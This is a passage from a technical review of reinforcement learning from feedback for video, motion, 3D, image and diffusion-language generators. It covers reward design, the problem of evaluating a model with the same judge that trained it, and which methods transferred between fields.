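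A second experiment used videos from a four-legged robot walking to a target. There was no list of correct steps, so the reward measured how closely the generated video resembled a recorded one. It used an image model to compare the frames, then checked whether the scene changed at a similar pace and whether the start and end matched. Errors in the robot's implied path fell by about half. Liu and colleagues call this reward verifiable too, but it is less strict than the maze rule because it depends on a learned image model and would penalise a video in which the robot reached the target by another good route.

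### A passed check is not a preference

A check tests one property of an output, while a person comparing two outputs can take everything into account. If a clear proof and an almost unreadable one both reach the right answer, the check gives them the same reward. Similarly, GenEval's checks couldn't detect that Flow-GRPO's pictures got worse without the KL penalty. Once every output in a group passes, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from, even though people could still rank the outputs.

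DeepSeek's researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1, only with rule-based rewards. Its accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for keeping to one language because people preferred the result, even though it slightly lowered accuracy. They also used learned reward models for general questions, where no rule could decide which answer was more helpful.

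People can also prefer an output that fails. A viewer might prefer a smooth, attractive maze video with a wrong path to a jerky one with the correct path, much as Qwen2.5-VL gave high scores to confident mistakes. Which signal should take priority depends on the use. A robot needs the correct path, while an animator might accept a small error for better movement. Somebody also had to decide that the shortest path was the right one, but a rule-based reward on its own isn't human feedback, because the training uses no human judgement of the outputs.

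### Testing with the reward that did the training

Learned judges create another difficulty when researchers measure progress. Write a judge's score as $r=q+e$, where $q$ is the quality people care about and $e$ is the judge's error. Training raises $r$, and it doesn't matter to the training algorithm which part goes up. The change in the score is

$$\Delta r=\Delta q+\Delta e$$

Suppose a judge's score rises by 1.0, of which 0.4 comes from better quality and 0.6 from the judge's error. Testing with the same judge would show the full 1.0. A separate judge with unrelated errors would show about 0.4 on average, and one that shared half of the first judge's error would show 0.7.

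For this reason, DreamReward's high scores on Reward3D, its own training reward, are weak evidence of quality. Motion-R1, a text-to-motion model from 2025, has a similar problem. It is trained with GRPO, and its reward uses pretrained text and motion encoders to measure how close a generated motion is to the description and to a recorded motion. The same encoders reportedly produce the text-match scores in its evaluation, so a higher score could mean that the motions fit their descriptions better or that the model learned to produce what these encoders score highly. Motion researchers have few alternatives because most rely on one standard evaluator for HumanML3D. MotionCritic could provide a partly independent check, but only on naturalness.

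*OmniNFT* (2026), which trains a model to generate video with sound, uses VideoAlign's visual score as both a reward and a test measure. The paper's scores for synchronisation and for how well the sound matches the text also serve both purposes. It also reports results on VBench and several other measures, which deserve more weight because they weren't part of the reward.

A second judge is useful even when the first one didn't supply the reward. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score the answers of models that play characters from videos, then used Gemini 3 Flash to score the same answers with the same instructions. The judges gave different absolute scores but ranked the models in much the same order. The ranking is therefore less likely to depend on the choice of judge, although both judges used the same criteria and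 could have missed the same faults.

The second judge should therefore differ from the first in its training data and design. Blind comparisons by people are an even better way to measure preference. A simulator can be a more independent test of physical success, as in CreFlow.

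## Did solutions from video, motion and 3D change the general methods?

Most RLHF methods started in text or images and then moved to video, motion and 3D. Han and colleagues suggest that the reverse also happens, writing that temporal dynamics in video and multi-view consistency in 3D "inform broader alignment methods", but they don't name a method as an example.

Solutions from video, motion and 3D could plausibly have changed the general methods. Developers often build video generators on top of image generators, so a fix found for one may suit the other. But two fields can also have similar methods because both borrowed from a third, or because separate groups solved the same problem. A fair test of transfer is whether a method made for a problem with one kind of output was later used for another. The later work should either credit the earlier work or use plainly the same mechanism.

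### Flow-DPO beyond video

Flow-DPO was designed and tested on video, but nothing in its loss is specific to frames or time, so it suits any flow-matching model. MotionFlux trains on human motion with much the same loss, and MR-FlowDPO applies DPO to music, using automatic scores to make the preference pairs.

MR-FlowDPO reports that gains in overall preference in its listening tests didn't consistently come with a better match between the music and its description. One version of Flow-DPO had a similar problem.

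It's hard to call Flow-DPO a solution to a video problem, though. Nearly all of its derivation comes from Diffusion-DPO, which was made for images. Researchers working on motion or music could have adapted Diffusion-DPO to flow matching themselves. The safest conclusion is that the three methods share an origin in image generation.

Flow-DPO's more original finding was that a constant $\beta$ worked better than the schedule it had derived, which restrained the model least when the video was mostly noise. A year later, *UniGRPO* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) made a similar change in image generation while training a model that writes a plan in words before it draws a picture. It started from Flow-GRPO, whose KL penalty multiplies the squared difference in velocity by a factor proportional to $(1-t)/t$. The same difference is therefore penalized 81 times as heavily at $t=0.1$, when the picture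 is almost clean, as at $t=0.9$.

Liu and colleagues argue that training exploits the weak penalty at high noise, so they dropped the factor and penalised

$$\big\|v_\theta(x_t)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)\big\|^2$$

equally at every step. Without any penalty, the pictures developed unnatural, oversaturated textures. The usual KL penalty held back the training reward considerably, but grid-like marks still appeared by step 250. The new penalty kept training stable and the textures realistic. This evidence consists of reward curves and sample pictures, so it doesn't show how large the difference would be on other models.

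Jie Liu is first author on the Flow-DPO, Flow-GRPO and UniGRPO papers, so the lesson from video may well have influenced the later work. But the passage introducing the new penalty justifies it without mentioning the video experiments.

DanceGRPO is a clearer case because it took shared starting noise, a remedy for reward hacking on video, and made it part of a method that also trains image generators. Sharing the noise hasn't become a general rule, since DiffusionNFT and *Advantage Weighted Matching* work with different starting noises.

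### Geometry as a reward for video

Multi-view consistency could also help ordinary video, where a house should keep its shape as the camera circles it. Carve3D's reward tests something similar by comparing views with a 3D reconstruction.

VIST3A uses this kind of comparison to train a video generator for making 3D scenes. The reward is therefore used to train a different kind of network, but still for the problem it was designed for.

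A geometric reward based on a single reconstruction assumes that nothing in the scene moves, which would create a new problem for ordinary video. If a dog runs past the house, no static scene can reproduce every frame, so the reward would treat the dog's movement as an error. Training could then remove that movement, as happened with VideoReward. To avoid this, the reward would have to ignore moving objects or be used only on clips where only the camera moves.

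EasyTune is the nearest candidate from human motion. Like VIST3A, it treats the network's input at each denoising step as fixed. Both respond to the trouble with long chains of gradients that Clark and colleagues had found in image generators, which is probably why the two teams arrived at similar remedies.

### Labels for parts of an answer

Text researchers already had separate labels for parts of an output before DenseDPO labelled each segment of a video clip. A long text, like a long clip, can be good in one place and bad in another. By 2023, OpenAI had collected human judgements of individual steps in solutions to maths problems. Even the 2017 experiments with simulated robots divided one judgement of a clip among its steps.

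RLHF for text has also used separate scores for different qualities. Han and colleagues credit Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, with pioneering separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. VideoReward's three scores came later. MJ-Video, another video reward model, goes further by assigning specialised parts of its network to five qualities, including safety and coherence. These designs suit video, but they don't show that video methods influenced text.

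If anything, methods from text may soon influence image generation. Liu and colleagues propose scoring the individual steps of the written plan their model makes before it draws a picture. At present, the model is rewarded for a good picture even if its plan was flawed.

### The missing probability returns to text

Diffusion language models, which fill in masked text, offer a stronger case for methods feeding back into text. In *GDSD*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite speed-ups of up to ten times over autoregressive models, but say that the quality of diffusion models still lags behind the best autoregressive ones.

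These models bring the problem of the missing likelihood back to text. Even a model that fills in one token at a time can write a three-word sentence in six orders, and the probability of the sentence depends on all of them. A ten-word sentence has more than 3.6 million possible orders. Ma and colleagues add in their survey that credit assignment also needs rethinking, because the text no longer grows from left to right.

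Researchers have tried two main solutions, and both resemble methods for images. The first adds up the log-probabilities of the steps the model really took, as DDPO does. This gives an exact figure for that path but takes a lot of compute, because the network predicts the whole text at every step. The cheaper solution masks random parts of a finished text and uses a bound:

$$\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{t,x_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k\ \mathrm{masked}}\log p_\theta(x_k\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

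Here $x_t$ is a copy of the text $x$ in which each token has a probability $t$ of being masked. Suppose half the tokens of a four-word text are masked, and the model gives the two missing words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Their logarithms add up to about -0.92, and dividing by 0.5 gives -1.83. The bound is the average of this value over many random masks. Diffusion-DPO and *Advantage Weighted Matching* use the same kind of bound for pictures.

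Tang and colleagues object to using this bound to compute the probability ratios in PPO and GRPO. If the bound is 0.5 below the true log-probability for the old model and 1.0 below it for the new one, the ratio comes out 39% too low. The sampler also generates text block by block and usually keeps its most confident predictions, so the texts' real probabilities differ from those the bound approximates. Such errors can make training collapse.

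### Training without the ratio

Guided Denoiser Self-Distillation (GDSD) avoids the ratio between whole-text probabilities. Each round has four steps:

1. The old model writes several answers to a prompt. Each answer's advantage $A$ is its reward minus the group's average.
2. Software masks random parts of the finished answers.
3. The old model, the model in training and the reference model each give a probability for the missing words. This is easy to compute, because the models predict each missing word separately.
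4. Training moves the new model's probability towards a target set by the old model and the advantage.

The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(x\mid x_t,c)}-\psi A\Big)^2+\beta\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid x_t,c)}\Big)^2\right]$$

where $\psi$ sets the strength of the reward. With $\psi=10$, an answer with an advantage of 0.2 has a target of 2. Ignoring the second term, the new model should therefore make the missing words about 7.4 times as probable as the old one did. An advantage of -0.2 asks for the opposite change. Going beyond the target increases the loss, as with IPO.

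To be a proper probability distribution, the target also needs a constant that depends on every text the model could write. The simpler version of GDSD leaves this constant out. The other version subtracts the average over the vocabulary from the log-probabilities at each position, which cancels the constant.

The table shows accuracy averaged over three answer lengths. In Countdown, the model must reach a target number using given numbers. GSM8K and MATH500 contain maths problems, and the last two tasks involve programming.

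| Model and task | Before training | Best earlier method | GDSD | GDSD, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, Sudoku | 8.5% | 71.8% | 81.3% | 91.4% |
| Dream-7B, Countdown | 11.2% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 83.5% |
| LLaDA-8B, Sudoku | 15.7% | 86.0% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, Countdown | 18.7% | 81.0% | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| LLaDA-8B, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, MATH500 | 37.0% | 39.5% | 40.6% | 40.1% |
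| LLaDA-8B, HumanEval-Plus | 31.7% | 35.0% | 38.6% | 39.2% |
| LLaDA-8B, MBPP | 38.8% | 42.7% | 42.0% | 43.3% |

The large gains are on puzzles with Dream-7B, and the Sudoku grids are only four by four. On LLaDA-8B, most improvements over earlier methods are small. Tang and colleagues tested their models every 100 training steps and reported the best version, and they took some results for competing methods from other papers, so differences of a point or two mean little. All of the rewards come from rules, such as checking an answer or running code, so the experiments involve no human feedback. They test a training method that RLHF could use.

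### What text took from image methods

GDSD resembles DiffusionNFT and *Advantage Weighted Matching*, which also corrupt finished outputs and train on the result. But its derivation, like DPO's, starts from the optimal model under a KL penalty. Tang and colleagues connect their loss to earlier work on ordinary language models and mention that a similar loss had been stable in PAR, an image method. They don't present GDSD as an adaptation of any image method, so a shared origin explains the resemblance better than a transfer does.

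Methods for continuous diffusion are hard to apply directly to text. DiffusionNFT, for example, trains on the velocity a model predicts, but a diffusion language model predicts a probability for each possible word instead.

For bad outputs, DiffusionNFT reflects the new model's velocity around the old model's. The result is always a possible velocity, because a velocity can be any number. Reflecting a language model's word probabilities, however, can produce invalid values. If the old model gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the new one gives it 0.1, reflecting the new value around the old one gives 1.1.

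Despite the difficulty, LFPO, a method from March 2026, has adapted DiffusionNFT to diffusion language models. According to Tang and colleagues, LFPO weights the ordinary unmasking loss by the reward and, following DiffusionNFT, builds a separate set of bad answers to train away from. They argue that with weighting alone the model learns too little from bad answers, so LFPO needs the extra set. Their comparisons don't include LFPO, so they don't show whether it works better than their own method. LFPO does meet the test for transfer, but the method it brought to text came from image generation, not from video, motion or 3D.

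### One method for words and pictures

Some image generators also fill in masked tokens that each represent part of a picture. In *Consolidating Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Discrete Diffusion Models*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted GRPO to generate both text and images this way and called the result MaskGRPO. They trained LLaDA on text and a related model, MMaDA, on images, so no single model learned from both.

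MaskGRPO masks part of a finished output and compares how well the new and old models predict the missing tokens. This gives the probability ratio for GRPO, using the kind of bound that Tang and colleagues later criticised. The update is the same for text and images, but the settings differ:

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to mask | Later tokens more often | All tokens equally often |
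| Lower limit on the masking rate | 60% | 80% |
| Sampling | Block by block, keeping the most confident guesses | Across the whole picture, with chance deciding how many tokens appear at each step |

The reasons come from the structure of the data. Answers to the same maths question often begin alike and differ later, so the later words are more informative for training. The parts of a picture are strongly related, so a few missing tokens are easy to guess from the rest. Lowering the limit to 40% for images made the new and old models diverge until training failed.

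Ma and colleagues also drew on text generation for MaskGRPO's image sampler, which they based on MDLM, a diffusion method for language. Before reinforcement learning, the sampler lowered MMaDA's GenEval score from 0.56 to 0.51 because some objects had unstable or deformed edges. After training, MMaDA scored 0.84 with the new sampler and 0.77 with the older one. The new sampler produced more varied pictures, which probably gave GRPO more useful differences to learn from.

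MaskGRPO raised LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 84.2% with answers of up to 256 tokens, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 82.1%. On images, it raised the GenEval score from 0.56 to 0.80 without the extra supervised training used to reach 0.84. MMaDA's own reinforcement-learning method, also called UniGRPO but different from the 2026 method, reached 0.63. The results support using one method for text and images, as long as the masking and sampling suit each one.

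### Training the words through the picture

The UniGRPO of 2026 trains words and pictures together. Its base model, Bagel, writes text autoregressively and makes images by flow matching. For each prompt, the model writes a group of plans and draws one picture from each. A reward model scores the finished pictures, and each picture's advantage then applies to every word of its plan and to the denoising steps in training:

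$$J=J_{\mathrm{text}}+\lambda J_{\mathrm{image}}$$

Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. The text part is ordinary GRPO and the image part is a modified Flow-GRPO. They also train without classifier-free guidance, because its extra network runs would multiply in longer exchanges of text and images.

The reward model was trained on users' preferences about how well pictures match prompts, so this is RLHF in the full sense. Human judgements of pictures change how the model writes. All the versions in the table write a plan first. A vision-language model produces the text-alignment score by checking the pictures for 150 prompts against a list of requirements.

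| Parts trained by reinforcement learning | Text alignment | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.777 | 0.82 |
| Picture only | 0.821 | 0.86 |
| Plan only | 0.808 | 0.88 |
| Both (UniGRPO) | 0.838 | 0.90 |

Training both the plan and the image worked best, and training only the plan raised the GenEval score more than training only the image did. This suggests that better planning can fix some errors in counting and layout. Training both together collapsed when the image part used a bound on the probability instead of Flow-GRPO's steps, although the same method worked when only the image part was trained.

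Han and colleagues describe a similar result for T2I-R1, which writes a plan and then generates image tokens. Training only the image tokens lowered a measure of variety from 6.98 to 6.26, while training the plan as well raised it to 8.20. For Motion-R1, adding written plans to the training raised the percentage of motions whose correct description ranked among the top three matches from 64% to 82%, although the reward and the test use the same encoders.

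In these systems, planning in words helps produce pictures or movement. UniGRPO's results don't show that the model became better at writing for any other purpose, and UniGRPO still trains the text with the same GRPO used for language models.

### The cases side by side

LFPO, which started from an image method, is the clearest case of transfer back to text. DanceGRPO's shared noise is a smaller documented case from video. A shared origin or parallel work explains the other ideas from video, motion and 3D better than transfer does.

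| Method or idea | Where it appears | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for flow matching | Video (Flow-DPO), motion (MotionFlux), music (MR-FlowDPO) | Shared origin | Diffusion-DPO for images supplies most of the method |
| Equal restraint at all noise levels | Video (Flow-DPO), images (UniGRPO) | Shared origin | Same first-named author, but no stated debt |
| Same starting noise within a group | Video, then images (DanceGRPO) | Documented transfer | A fix for video became part of a joint method, within one paper |
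| Checking views against a 3D reconstruction | 3D (Carve3D), a video generator (VIST3A) | Shared origin | Both systems use it to make 3D objects or scenes |
| Treating each step's input as fixed | Motion (EasyTune), 3D (VIST3A) | Parallel work | Both respond to a known problem with long chains of gradients |
| Labels for parts of an output | Text (maths steps), video (DenseDPO) | Parallel work | Text had them first |
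| Separate scores for different qualities | Text (Llama 2), video (VideoReward) | Parallel work | Text had them first |
| Training without likelihoods on good and bad outputs | Images (DiffusionNFT), then text (LFPO) | Documented transfer | LFPO extends DiffusionNFT |
| Matching a target set by the reward | Text (GDSD), images (PAR) | Shared origin | Both belong to a family of losses already used for language models |
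| GRPO | Text, then images (Flow-GRPO, MaskGRPO, UniGRPO) | Documented transfer | The image methods build openly on the text method |
| Sampling masked tokens by probability | Text (MDLM), then images (MaskGRPO) | Documented transfer | MaskGRPO credits MDLM |
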